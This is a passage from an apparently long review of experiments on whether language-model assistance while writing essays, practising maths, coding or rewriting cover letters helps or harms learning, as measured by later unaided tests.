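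The 0.19 SD describes the same essay before and after revision, so it does not show whether the pupils became better writers. Suppose the model tells a pupil that her second paragraph needs an example. She adds one and the essay improves. She may have learned to look for missing examples, which would improve her next essay too, or she may only have learned to do what the comment asked. The revision would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart researchers would need to have both groups write on a new topic, without comments, a week or more later.

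The trial also cannot show whether it is better to draft before using the model or after, since all 459 pupils drafted first. It compares comments with no comments, but a writer deciding how to work needs to compare getting comments on his own draft with editing a draft by the model. An experiment on that choice would randomly assign people to one order or the other, give them specific material to learn from the writing, and test them on it later without the model. The case for drafting first currently depends more on older research into memory and correction than on experiments with language models.

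Drafting first also protects only the passages the writer has drafted. Daniel wrote 1,850 words of his article before he opened the model, but he had not attempted the one paragraph that would have taught him something. The rule has to apply to the hard passage itself. Ruth's first attempt, "because the groups differ in size", was wrong, but if she had shown it to a model, she could have learned that each treatment had 350 patients and had her own guess to correct. If a writer leaves a gap and asks the model to fill it, the model has no attempt to comment on and will write the paragraph instead.

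## The Middlebury experiment on essays and unaided tests

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, two economists at Middlebury College in Vermont. The MIT study and the trial of 117 students couldn't show how much people learn about a subject when a model helps them write about it, and this experiment comes closer. The researchers had 211 undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic, with or without AI, then tested them all without AI on the same day and again a week later. On average, the students who could use AI learned more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

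### How the experiment worked

Each student wrote about one randomly assigned topic, either blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They knew little about these topics, and got only 30% of the answers right on a short multiple-choice pretest. They then had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had a link to an introductory article that takes about five minutes to read. The essay questions required judgement as well as facts. One asked which of three barriers to carbon capture (technical limits, cost or policy) people should overcome first, and why.

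Students were also randomly assigned to one of two computer rooms, and the room allowed to use AI was chosen at random. In the AI room, ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, was already open in a browser tab, and a proctor told students they could use it if they normally would for an assignment. Students in the other room could use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered five new questions without AI, notes or the internet.

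About a week later, 205 of the 211 students came back for a ten-question test and a new essay on the same topic, both unaided. The researchers had not told them to expect further tests, and only 5% had looked up anything about the topic in between. Correct answers and good essays earned tickets in a lottery with 30 prizes of $100.

In a plan dated April 2025, Contractor and Reyes predicted that the AI group would write better essays at first but do worse on both unaided tests and on the later essay. They based this on the generation effect, expecting some students to read the model's text instead of writing their own. They used the average benefit of 0.40 SD from the pooled word experiments to decide how many students to recruit. A result that contradicts the researchers' published prediction is somewhat more believable than one that confirms it, because they had no obvious reason to look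 for it.

### What the students learned

The table gives the average effect of being allowed to use AI, from the October 2026 version of the paper. The ranges show which true effects are reasonably compatible with the data.

| | Average without AI | Gain with AI access | Gain in SD | Plausible range in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.53 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.44 |
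| Essay written while AI was available | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.63 |
| Unaided essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.03 to 0.51 |

On each test, the AI group's advantage was a little more than a third of a question per student. The advantage a week later is less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. About half of the original gain survived, but the data are also compatible with all or none of it surviving.

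The results are not compatible with serious harm to the average student. If access to the model had lowered students' scores by 0.2 SD, an experiment of this size would almost never have produced these results. The trial of 117 students provided weaker evidence because it could not rule out a loss of 0.3 SD.

The first essays are weak evidence of learning, since an AI detector attributed 29% of the AI group's text to a model, compared with 7% of the other group's. The second essays contained almost no machine text in either group, so their quality reflects what the students could do themselves. The AI group's second essays were better mainly in their use of evidence and in style.

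About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI used it, so the figures in the table average over users and non-users. If permission alone made no difference to the students who didn't use AI, the gain among users was larger, at 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD a week later.

Contractor and Reyes have revised the paper several times, and their estimates have changed although the students and tests were the same. In a March 2026 draft, they reported gains of 0.25 SD on the first test and 0.27 SD a week later, so the advantage did not seem to fade. In July, they reported 0.27 SD for both tests, or 6.7 and 5.1 points. The essay results changed more. In the July version, essays written with AI were hardly better than the others (0.17 SD, which could easily be chance), and the later unaided essays improved in style and relevance. By October, the researchers had replaced the AI model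 that supplies half of each grade and excluded 23 human graders who failed a comprehension check. Better style in the unaided essays appears in both the July and October versions, so it is the safest of the essay findings.

### Less writing, more reading

Both groups worked for about 33 of the 35 minutes. Students without AI spent 53% of their time writing, which included planning and taking notes, and 44% reading and searching. Students with AI spent about 5 percentage points less of their time writing and about 4 points more reading and searching. Each difference amounts to less than two minutes.

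A shift this small can hardly explain the whole gain. Contractor and Reyes think that the model mostly acted as a tutor, so that students got more out of each minute of reading. The chat logs partly support this, since the most common request, made by 56% of the students in the AI room, was to have a concept explained. Students in the AI room also enjoyed the task slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance. Although they had learned more, they did not feel that they knew more, and both groups rated their knowledge at just under 5 out of 10 after the first session.

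The logs also show that 29% of the students in the AI room asked ChatGPT to draft text and 23% asked it to edit, but when the researchers asked a week later, only 17% and 14% reported doing so. The gap is not exact, because some students may have forgotten and a language model sorted the requests. Still, polls such as HEPI's rely on what students report, so they may understate how often students delegate work to AI.

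### Asking for explanations and asking for text

Contractor and Reyes distinguish augmentation, where the model works with the student by explaining or commenting, from automation, where it does the work for the student. One student they count as an automation user asked for a response paper of at least 500 words, pasted back a lightly edited version, and asked for its word count. An augmentation user asked ChatGPT what the main technical challenges of CRISPR were, which one to address first, and how to overcome it.

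The second example shows that students can delegate much of their thinking even when their use of the model counts as augmentation. One CRISPR essay question asked students which challenge was most important to address first and which approaches showed promise. This student asked the model much the same questions, one at a time. The student still had to write the essay, unlike Daniel with his paragraph on kidney stones, but the model had already supplied a judgement for the student to defend.

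The researchers compared each kind of user with all the students who had no AI. Their results depend heavily on how they sorted the students.

| Version and group | Students | Test, same day | Essay with AI available | Test, a week later | Unaided essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, any automation use | 29 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| July, any augmentation use | 43 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
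| October, automation only | 7 | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| October, both kinds | 20 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| October, augmentation only | 46 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

All effects are in standard deviations (SD). In July, Contractor and Reyes had a language model label the conversations, and a student who used ChatGPT in both ways counted in both groups. For the October version, a research assistant read the logs, and students who used it in both ways formed a separate group. That left only seven students who had purely delegated. A newer language model labelled the same conversations and found 18 such students.

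In both versions, students who had the model write for them handed in better essays, but the advantage was gone a week later. This is the most reliable and least surprising part of the comparison. The detector attributed 86% of the seven automation users' text to AI, so their first grade mostly reflected the model's writing.

For the 20 students who did both, the detector attributed 57% of their text to AI, yet they later scored about as well as students who only asked for explanations. If that held up in a larger group, it would suggest that students can delegate much of the writing and still keep what they learned from the explanations. With a group this small, their true advantage on the later test could be as large as 0.7 SD, or they could have a modest disadvantage.

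None of these comparisons is a fair test of delegating, because the students chose how to use the model. The automation users spent 32% less time reading and searching than the augmentation users, and 15% less time on the task overall. They may have been in a hurry or uninterested in the topic, and might have learned less with any tool. A fair test would compare the automation users with the students without AI who would have delegated if they could, but nobody knows who those students were.

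A proper test would randomly assign how students use AI. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, mostly outside essay writing, that gave learners the same AI tool but steered some of them away from having it do the work. In four of the experiments, those learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher than the others on later tests.

### "Undermines" and "adds nothing"

Someone who delegates an essay to a language model might learn less about the subject than by writing it themselves, or about as much. Delegating undermines learning only in the first case. In the second, they have a better essay without the extra knowledge it seems to show.

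In the July version, the automation users did no worse than the students without AI on any measure. A week later, they scored 0.19 SD higher on the test and about the same on the essay, and the data made a loss of much more than 0.2 SD on the test unlikely. The October estimates are below zero, but with only seven students, the true difference on the test could be anywhere from a loss of 1 SD to a gain of 0.5 SD. Neither version shows that delegating undermined learning, but the October version is too imprecise to rule it out.

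If students who delegated the essay to AI learned as much as those who wrote it themselves, that would be a striking result for people who believe in learning by writing. Students without AI went from 31% correct before they started to 56% afterwards, so a student who delegated the essay and kept up with them would have learned a lot from the reading and the model's text. The students who wrote the essay themselves would then have gained little from composing it, at least as far as a multiple-choice test can detect. This is plausible, since note-takers learned as much as essay writers in one of Arnold and colleagues' experiments.

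On that reading, the delegating students lost only the extra learning they might have got by asking the model questions. A week later, the augmentation users were 0.24 SD ahead of the students without AI, though even this difference could be due to chance, and the students who asked questions may have been keener to begin with.

### Weak points of the experiment

With five multiple-choice questions, the tests could separate students only roughly, and they mainly covered facts and basic concepts. None of the questions resembled the one about infections that Ruth and Daniel faced. The unaided essays required more of students, but graders can give a high mark to a well-written essay with the right facts without knowing whether its author could use them elsewhere.

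The AI group also cheated more on the first test. About 4% of the students without AI and 17% of those with it broke the rules, according to proctors or the students' own later admissions. In July, Contractor and Reyes estimated the possible effect by multiplying the extra cheating by the difference in scores between cheaters and everyone else. The result was 2.2 points, at most about a third of the gain. In October, they repeated the calculation separately for cheating that proctors saw and cheating that students admitted, and got 17% and 22% of the gain. Leaving out the students who admitted cheating cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, but it also makes the groups less alike, because most of those students were in one group. Nobody seems to have cheated on the test a week later, so that test is a cleaner measure of learning, though its result is less certain.

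According to the April 2025 plan, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or more. Every average gain was smaller, and small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The students also had unusually high SAT scores, averaging 1386 out of 1600. In the July version, the least able quarter gained almost nothing (about 0.05 SD) and more able students gained more, though the quarters were too small for this to be more than a hint. If the pattern is real, the result may not apply to weaker students.

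Models newer than GPT-4o explain things better and make fewer mistakes, so students should learn more by asking them questions. The newer models also write better essays. In the theoretical model that Contractor and Reyes use to interpret their results, a student delegates when the AI's essay is good enough compared with what he would write himself, and the more he values knowledge, the better it has to be. With stronger models, students who ask questions could therefore learn more while others switch from asking to delegating, so average learning could rise or fall.

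### Fixed study time

The most important limit on the result is that the experiment held study time almost constant. It measured how much students learned per hour, but learning also depends on how many hours they study. In ordinary coursework, many students use a model to spend less time on their work.

Students without AI improved by about 26 points between the pretest and the first test, and students with AI by about 33. If learning rose in proportion to time, the AI group would have matched the others after about 26 of the 33 minutes they worked. By this rough estimate, a student who used the model to finish seven minutes early would learn as much as a student without AI, and one who finished even earlier would learn less. The first minutes of study probably teach the most, so students may be able to save more than seven minutes before they learn less. But Daniel spent two minutes on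 a passage that took Ruth an hour, and no plausible gain in learning per minute would make up for that difference.

Even in the laboratory, where there was little else to do, the seven automation users worked for less time than the others. Some evidence from Chinese secondary schools suggests the same pattern, since the exam losses that researchers have linked to AI there fall mainly on pupils who finish their homework fastest. Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall. They argue that students who cared only about their grades used to learn something anyway, because they had to read and write to get good ones. A student who can get the same grade by using a model no longer has to do that work.

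The 35-minute limit may also have made AI look more useful than it would be to someone with no deadline. Students without AI spent more than half of their time on writing activities, which left about a quarter of an hour for everything else, so any help with the writing freed some time to read. A blogger can read for as long as he likes before and after he writes, as Karnofsky does, so he doesn't badly need the time that a drafting model would save. A model that explains a difficult source would still help him.

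A writer who wants to understand a subject decides how long to spend on it. The experiment suggests that using a model is likely to help him if he puts the time it saves back into the subject, by checking the explanation or reading further. The experiment did not test what happens to people who stop when the text is finished.

### What the students expected

At the end of the second session, the students guessed how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students who had worked without AI thought it would have raised their score by 25.5 points, but the measured effect was 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its benefit at 3.0 points on average.

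Contractor and Reyes take this as a sign that experience with the tool corrects people's expectations. They may be right, but almost all the students had used AI for college work before, including those who overestimated it. Some of the students without AI may have imagined having ChatGPT during the test, when it could have supplied the answers. An accurate average also doesn't mean that individual students judged their own case well. In the July figures, 45% of the AI group thought AI had made no difference, 38% thought it had helped and 17% thought it had hurt.

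Most students expected AI's effect on learning to depend on how people use it. Among analysable answers to an open question about AI and learning in college, 40% mentioned using it for explanations or tutoring, 43% mentioned shortcuts or cheating, and many mentioned both. So students already knew the distinction that the researchers drew from the chat logs, and some still delegated work to AI.

### Fourteen other trials

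Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 24 estimates from 14 other experiments. Each experiment gave an AI tool to some students but not others, then measured learning on an unaided test. The average effect was 0.19 SD, and the true average plausibly lies between 0.08 and 0.29. The average was 0.18 in the July version, which had one fewer experiment and included the Middlebury estimates. The median effect across 747 randomized trials of educational programmes with standardised tests is 0.10 SD. This comparison favours AI, because a researcher's own test on material that students have just studied usually detects gains more easily than a standardised one.

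The range of 0.08 to 0.29 is for the average effect and doesn't predict the result in a new classroom. The individual estimates run from a loss of 0.19 SD, among Turkish pupils practising mathematics, to a gain of 0.86, among American undergraduates studying construction engineering with a structured set of prompts. Seven of the 24 are below zero, most of them slightly. The six that reach 0.40 SD or more all come from experiments with fewer than 200 students. In the four experiments with more than 500, the estimates run from −0.19 to 0.26 SD. As with the word experiments, some small trials with disappointing results may never have been published.

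The tools and tasks in the pool also differ too much for the average to apply to any one of them. Some tools were ordinary chatbots and others gave only hints, and the students were mostly solving problems, writing code, or studying medicine or a language. Few had to write an essay. In the engineering experiment, students who used the same assistant without the structured prompts gained only 0.09 SD.

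## Practice in which a model supplies the hard step

At Middlebury, students who had ChatGPT write their essays could still learn from what they read. Practice problems offer less chance to learn by reading, because pupils learn from them mainly by working out the answer. In several experiments, researchers let people practise with a model that could do this work for them, then tested them without it. In mathematics, data analysis and programming, people who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse than people who practised without one, but people who practised writing cover letters with AI did better.

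### Answers and hints

The biggest loss in Contractor and Reyes's comparison, 0.19 SD, came from a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised problems on it and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards pupils' grades.

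The researchers gave each class one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others had a laptop with a chat window running GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to help with the problem and do what the pupil asked. The rest had a chat window that looked the same, but the model had the teachers' solutions, a list of likely mistakes, and instructions never to give a full solution.

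In one problem, pupils had to find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A pupil has to find the slope of the given line, 2/3, and remember that parallel lines have the same slope. She then writes the equation of the line with that slope through the point and simplifies it to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. With the ordinary chat, she could ask for the answer and copy it. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints the instructions for the hint version. The model had to ask what she had done so far and where she was stuck, and give no help until she replied. It could then point out a mistake, such as taking the slope to be 2, and supply the next step if necessary.

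The table shows average scores, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

| Practice with | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chat | 42% | 27% |
| Chat with hints | 65% | 32% |

Pupils with the ordinary chat did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems but 17% worse on the exam, a loss of about 5 percentage points (plausible range 1 to 10). Pupils with hints scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice but almost the same on the exam, where the true difference is plausibly no more than two or three points either way. The hints therefore removed the harm but produced no detectable gain on the exam.

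In both chat groups, neither practice scores nor pupils' own impressions were a good guide to learning. Compared with the textbook group, pupils with the ordinary chat did not think they had learned less, and those with hints thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

The ordinary chat might have hurt pupils by misleading them or by letting them copy. Bastani and colleagues sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time, and most of its errors were in method rather than arithmetic. But pupils did not do clearly worse on exam problems when the model had often got the matching practice problems wrong. Errors in method and arithmetic also lowered practice scores by similar amounts, although pupils who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Both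 findings suggest that pupils were mostly copying.

A newer model would get far more of these problems right, but the researchers estimate that pupils would still have lost about 3.5 points on the exam if the model had made no mistakes. That estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero loss, but it gives no reason to think that accuracy alone would have prevented the loss.

Pupils with the hint version sent more messages and spent 13% more time with the chat. Over the four sessions, more of them attempted answers or asked for help instead of asking for the solution. However, unlike the ordinary chat, this version had the correct solutions, withheld them, and asked for the pupil's own attempt first. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

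In *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (January 2026), Andy Tao Li, De Liu and Teng Ye also varied how the model responded. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of their paper, they ran a randomised trial with 583 students in 12 university analytics courses. Students practised with a search engine, standard ChatGPT, or ChatGPT with about 200 words of extra instructions. These told it to help students break the problem down and to supply background knowledge, but never to give the final answer.

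Students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.1 points higher than the search-engine group during practice but 4.2 points lower on a paper exam with similar problems. On multiple-choice questions, they scored 7.7 points lower. Students with the guided version scored 9.2 points higher on the exam than the search-engine group, and about 13 points higher than students with standard ChatGPT. They were still ahead in an assessment weeks later.

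The guided version therefore did more than the Turkish hints, which only prevented a loss. One possible reason is that it supplied background knowledge, which the pupils in Turkey already had in their textbooks. Another is that the students who used it were better prepared. Those who knew the course well gained most from the guided version, much as the older pupils in Chen and colleagues' experiment gained more from producing answers themselves. A student who knows too little to use a hint may only be confused when the model gives one instead of the answer. The pupils in Turkey averaged 32% on the exam when they practised without a chatbot, so many of them may have known too little to use the hints.

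The review emphasises the time students spent practising. Each extra minute with the guided version was associated with 4.3 more exam points, while extra time with standard ChatGPT was associated with no gain. But students chose how long to practise, and the more motivated ones may have practised longer and learned more for other reasons. Students also used the standard version 12.9% more often, even though they rated the guided version as more useful, so writers may not choose the more useful tool either.

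*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial, found smaller benefits from a carefully designed tool. It studied more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils who practised mathematics on software, with or without AI support. Pupils with AI worked through fewer questions and got more of them right. A week later, results were most encouraging for pupils who had AI support and also had to show mastery of a topic before moving on. Even those gains were only borderline statistically significant, and were concentrated in material the pupils had practised.

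### Code that somebody else wrote

A person can hand in a good program, like a good article, without understanding it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers learn less about an unfamiliar tool when a model can write the code. The tool was Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once, such as updating a clock while it waits for data.

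Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was to write a timer that counts the seconds while other parts of the program run, and the second was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions, examples and web search. A random half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a full solution to both tasks. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could and paid them $150 regardless of the result. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they understood the concepts and could read and find errors in code that used Trio.

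Programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, which Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The gap is 0.74 SD, but with only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD. Programmers with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing requests. But all of them finished the second task, while four of the 26 programmers without the assistant ran out of time.

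Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the assistant learned more partly because they hit more errors. The median programmer hit three errors without the assistant and one with it. Some were typing mistakes, from which the programmers learned nothing, but others came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, Python prints a warning when a program creates a job and never waits for it to run, and to get rid of that warning a programmer has to learn when Trio needs to wait. The gap in quiz scores was widest on the questions about finding errors. Ruth learned in the same way from the two totals of 350, which contradicted her explanation. Nobody controlled how many errors each programmer met, so this part of the account is a plausible guess.

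Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people using the assistant and sorted them into six patterns.

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
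| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and repair the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The average of these scores, weighted by the number of people, is about 51%. Programmers without the assistant must therefore have averaged about 66%. The seven who asked only about concepts and the three who asked for code with explanations did about as well as those without the assistant. Using the assistant carefully seems to have protected learning without adding to it, unless the scores of the two people at the top of the table reflect more than chance.

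Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, wrote in its own summary that how people used the assistant "influenced" what they retained. The experiment does not show this, because the programmers chose their own way of working. Someone who was already lost might have repeatedly asked for repairs and would have scored badly anyway. Shen and Tamkin also defined the patterns of use after watching the recordings, which made it easier to find ones that matched the scores. The 15-point gap between the two randomly assigned groups is much better evidence. Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, also had no commercial reason to want that result.

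Programmers who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but did not score noticeably better on the quiz. In Arnold and colleagues' work on essays, students who took notes with the passage in view likewise did no better than students who highlighted it. A writer who retypes a model's paragraph probably learns little from it without also thinking about it.

A second programming experiment also found a loss. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 people wrote code with AI and 26 without it, and those without it scored higher on a retention quiz both times they took it. The first question asked them to recall a line from the code they had handed in. Right after the session, 22 of the 26 who had worked alone recalled one accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 who had used AI. When they took the quiz again later, 12 of the 29 AI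 users could not recall any part of a line, compared with one of the 26 others. ChatGPT users in the MIT study had similar difficulty quoting their essays. But people working alone took nearly twice as long over the last task (11.4 minutes against 5.9), so the difference may come partly from time spent with the code. The question also tested whether people remembered a line, not whether they knew what it did.

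An earlier programming experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no clear loss among 69 beginners, some of whom learned with a tool that generates code. A day after the training, both groups scored about 60% on writing and modifying programs unaided. A week later, the beginners who had used the tool scored 59% on writing programs and the others 50%, a difference that chance could easily produce. These figures leave out topics on which a learner got less than halfway through the training, so they are weak evidence about the people who struggled most. A model that can write the answer therefore often reduces learning, but the amount varies widely and is sometimes too small to detect.

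### Learning from a finished letter

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found the opposite with writing. Participants recruited online first spent two minutes improving a bad cover letter, then had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as keeping a text brief and making it easy to navigate. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 2,238 people to rewrite a second bad letter with an AI tool, rewrite it alone, or skip the practice. The tool instantly rewrote the letter to follow the five principles. For example, it cut a long paragraph about an applicant's virtues to three short points with bold headings. Finally, everyone rewrote a third letter in seven minutes without AI.

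People who had practised with the AI tool wrote letters 0.38 SD better than those who had practised alone, and 0.47 SD better than those who had not practised at all. They had spent slightly less time practising, pressed about a quarter as many keys, and reported less effort. A day later they were still 0.41 SD ahead of those who had practised alone. Nearly two-thirds of 150 other people who were told about the experiment expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI.

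Practising alone was a low standard to beat, however. People who had spent about four minutes rewriting one letter alone did no better a day later than people who had not practised. This was true even though everyone who rewrote the letter saw a suggestion for improvement afterwards.

In another experiment with a tougher comparison, the researchers had 2,997 people draft a letter alone and revise it the next day with the AI tool, with Google, or with a professional editor's comments and rewritten version. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience. On a new letter written without help, the AI group scored 0.46 SD higher than the Google group and 0.20 SD higher than the editor group.

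GPT-4o scored the letters on how well they followed the same five principles that the tool applied. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o's scores nearly as well as they agreed with each other, and scoring with a different company's model gave similar results. But the scores measure whether people had learned those five principles, and a letter can follow all of them and still be poor. When other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, the differences were smaller. They chose letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. People who had learned from AI and people who had learned from editors did equally well, at 51%.

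The most informative experiment, with 2,003 people, replaced the group that skipped practice with a group that only read. The readers saw the AI's improved version of the letter but could not edit it, and they were not told where it came from. They spent over two minutes less than people who worked with the tool. On the unaided test, they did as well as people who had used the tool and scored 0.37 SD higher than people who had practised alone. A day later, their advantage over people who had practised alone was 0.32 SD. The tool's benefit therefore seems to have come from reading one good letter.

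This counts against Samoilov's doubts about learning to write from somebody else's rewrites. The generation effect would also lead people to expect more from practice than from reading, but the word experiments tested memory for particular items, while Lira's participants had to apply five rules to a new letter.

### Form and subject

Daniel also read a good piece of writing by a model, and he may have learned a little about explaining a statistical puzzle briefly. Why should a reader learn to write a cover letter from an example but not learn about Simpson's paradox from one?

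Everything that earns a cover letter a good score is visible on the page, including the short sentences, the headings and the order of the points. Lira's participants had just learned the five principles, so they could recognise each one in the example letter. The next letter needed the same kinds of changes, and anyone who imitated the example's visible features did well. Participants did not need to learn any facts, since the bad letter already contained the applicant's experience and skills.

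A paragraph explaining the kidney-stone figures gives a conclusion and a reason, but not why the size of the groups makes no difference or when the explanation stops applying. If Daniel wrote a paragraph about infections in the same form, it would be just as clear and brief but would recommend the wrong treatment. A reader can copy the form of a good example into the next case, but can reuse its explanation only if they understand what it depends on.

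Lira and colleagues similarly doubt that one example would work as well in mathematics or programming, because the final answer to a problem often does not show how someone reached it.

The contrast between form and subject is not absolute, though, because beginners do learn mathematics from worked examples, at least when they then solve a similar problem themselves. The ordinary chat in Turkey could also show each step of a solution, but pupils mostly asked it for answers, and about half of the answers were wrong. The school rewarded copying by counting practice scores towards grades. Lira's readers had no incentive to copy and could only read the letter.

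A writer could set up the same conditions for himself. He could ask the model to explain each step of the kidney-stone problem and what would change the conclusion, then work through a different table alone, using the paragraph as a worked example. He could also have the model rewrite a passage he already understands and study the rewrite, as Lira's participants did. This might improve his writing, and he would lose little of the knowledge he set out to get from the article.

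### Who did the thinking that the test required

The next table compares the four experiments that gave people a model and then tested them without it. Each result is relative to practice without AI, which in the analytics courses meant practice with a search engine.

| Experiment and tool | What the learner still had to do | Did the learner have to try first? | Test without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
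| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chat | Check the answer, or just copy it | No | Similar maths problems | 0.2 SD lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | Most of the steps | Yes | Similar maths problems | No difference |
| Li, Liu and Ye, standard ChatGPT | Check the answer, or just copy it | No | Similar analytics problems | 4.2 points lower |
| Li, Liu and Ye, guided version | Reach the final answer | No, but the model withheld the answer | Similar analytics problems | 9.2 points higher |
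| Shen and Tamkin | As much or as little as they chose | No | Questions about concepts, code and errors | 0.74 SD lower |
| Lira and colleagues, AI tool | Check and edit a finished letter | No | Rewriting another letter | 0.38 SD higher |
| Lira and colleagues, example only | Read a finished letter | No | Rewriting another letter | 0.37 SD higher |

Whether people tried the task first does not distinguish the good results from the bad ones. Lira's readers did well without attempting the letter they read, although all of them had briefly edited a different one. The two programmers with the highest quiz scores had the assistant write the code before they tried to understand it. The Turkish hint version required an attempt but also withheld the answer. In the experiment where everyone wrote a draft before getting help from AI, Google or an editor, no group got help without drafting first. None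 of the four experiments randomly varied the order, so we cannot tell from them whether a writer should attempt the hard passage before asking a model.

Comparing the practice with the test helps explain the pattern in the results. The maths exam required pupils to find answers, which the ordinary chat had done for them during practice. The quiz on Trio required programmers to spot errors, but the assistant had prevented most of the errors they would have met. The letter-writing test required people to apply five visible rules, and the model's letter had shown them how. On this account, a model does harm when it takes over the thinking that the learner will later need and leaves only the product to look at. The explanation fits all four experiments, but nobody proposed it before seeing the results, and the experiments also differed in the learners' ages, the rewards and the time available.

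Low scores without AI may also reflect less persistence, not just missing knowledge. In *With or Without* (Gold, 2026), a school teacher summarises three experiments by Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues, in which people who had worked with AI gave up sooner when they had to work without it. If the same happened in Turkey, some of the pupils may have known more than their exam scores suggest but stopped trying too early. The practical result is much the same for a writer, because a hard passage takes persistence as well as knowledge.

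### Handing over one step

Daniel wrote almost the whole article himself and delegated one paragraph. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to do that, but three come close in different ways.

Four programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study began by thinking for themselves and asking the assistant only a question or two, but by the second task they were having it write all the code. They scored 35%, no better than the four who had delegated everything from the start, largely because they had learned none of the concepts in the second task. This is what we would expect if people learn only from the parts they do themselves. But it is very weak evidence, because there were only four of them and they chose to work that way. They may have turned to the assistant because they were already finding Trio too hard.

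The hint version in the Turkish study is more encouraging for writers who want limited help. It could give a pupil the next step only after she had shown her work, and the exam scores of pupils who used it did not suffer. A writer could do the same by showing a model his failed attempt at the hard passage and asking only for the next step. Ruth might then have learned that each treatment had 350 patients, and still had to work out why the mix of stones mattered.

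In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. The cost of asking for help varied between groups. In the last phase, people who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, about 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not. Scores during the phase with AI also overestimated how well people would do without it. Slower solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so part of the gap probably existed from the beginning. The researchers tried to allow for this with a statistical model that separates initial ability from improvement, and still found a link between how people had used the AI and how much they improved. Comparing people who faced different costs would be a cleaner test, since nobody chose their own cost.

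A simple experiment could test the effect of delegating the hard passage. Researchers could give people sources on an unfamiliar subject, ask them to write an article, and have them mark the point that they could not yet explain. They would then randomly assign people to write that passage themselves or receive a model's paragraph for it. A third group could receive a model's paragraph for a passage they already understood. If only those who gave up the hard passage did worse on a question like the one about infections, the loss would come from delegating that passage in particular. If both groups with a model's paragraph did equally badly, delegating any part of the article would be enough to cause the loss.

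The researchers would also have to monitor participants closely. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem only by switching recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings. Writers stuck on a hard passage would have at least as strong a reason to cheat.

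## What remains after days, weeks and years

Few trials of language models have tested people more than a week after they studied, but someone who writes about a subject to understand it usually hopes to still know it a year later. Longer delays make the results more relevant to writers but harder to interpret, because participants drop out and other things that happen to them in the meantime could explain their scores.

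### Three days after taking notes or asking a chatbot

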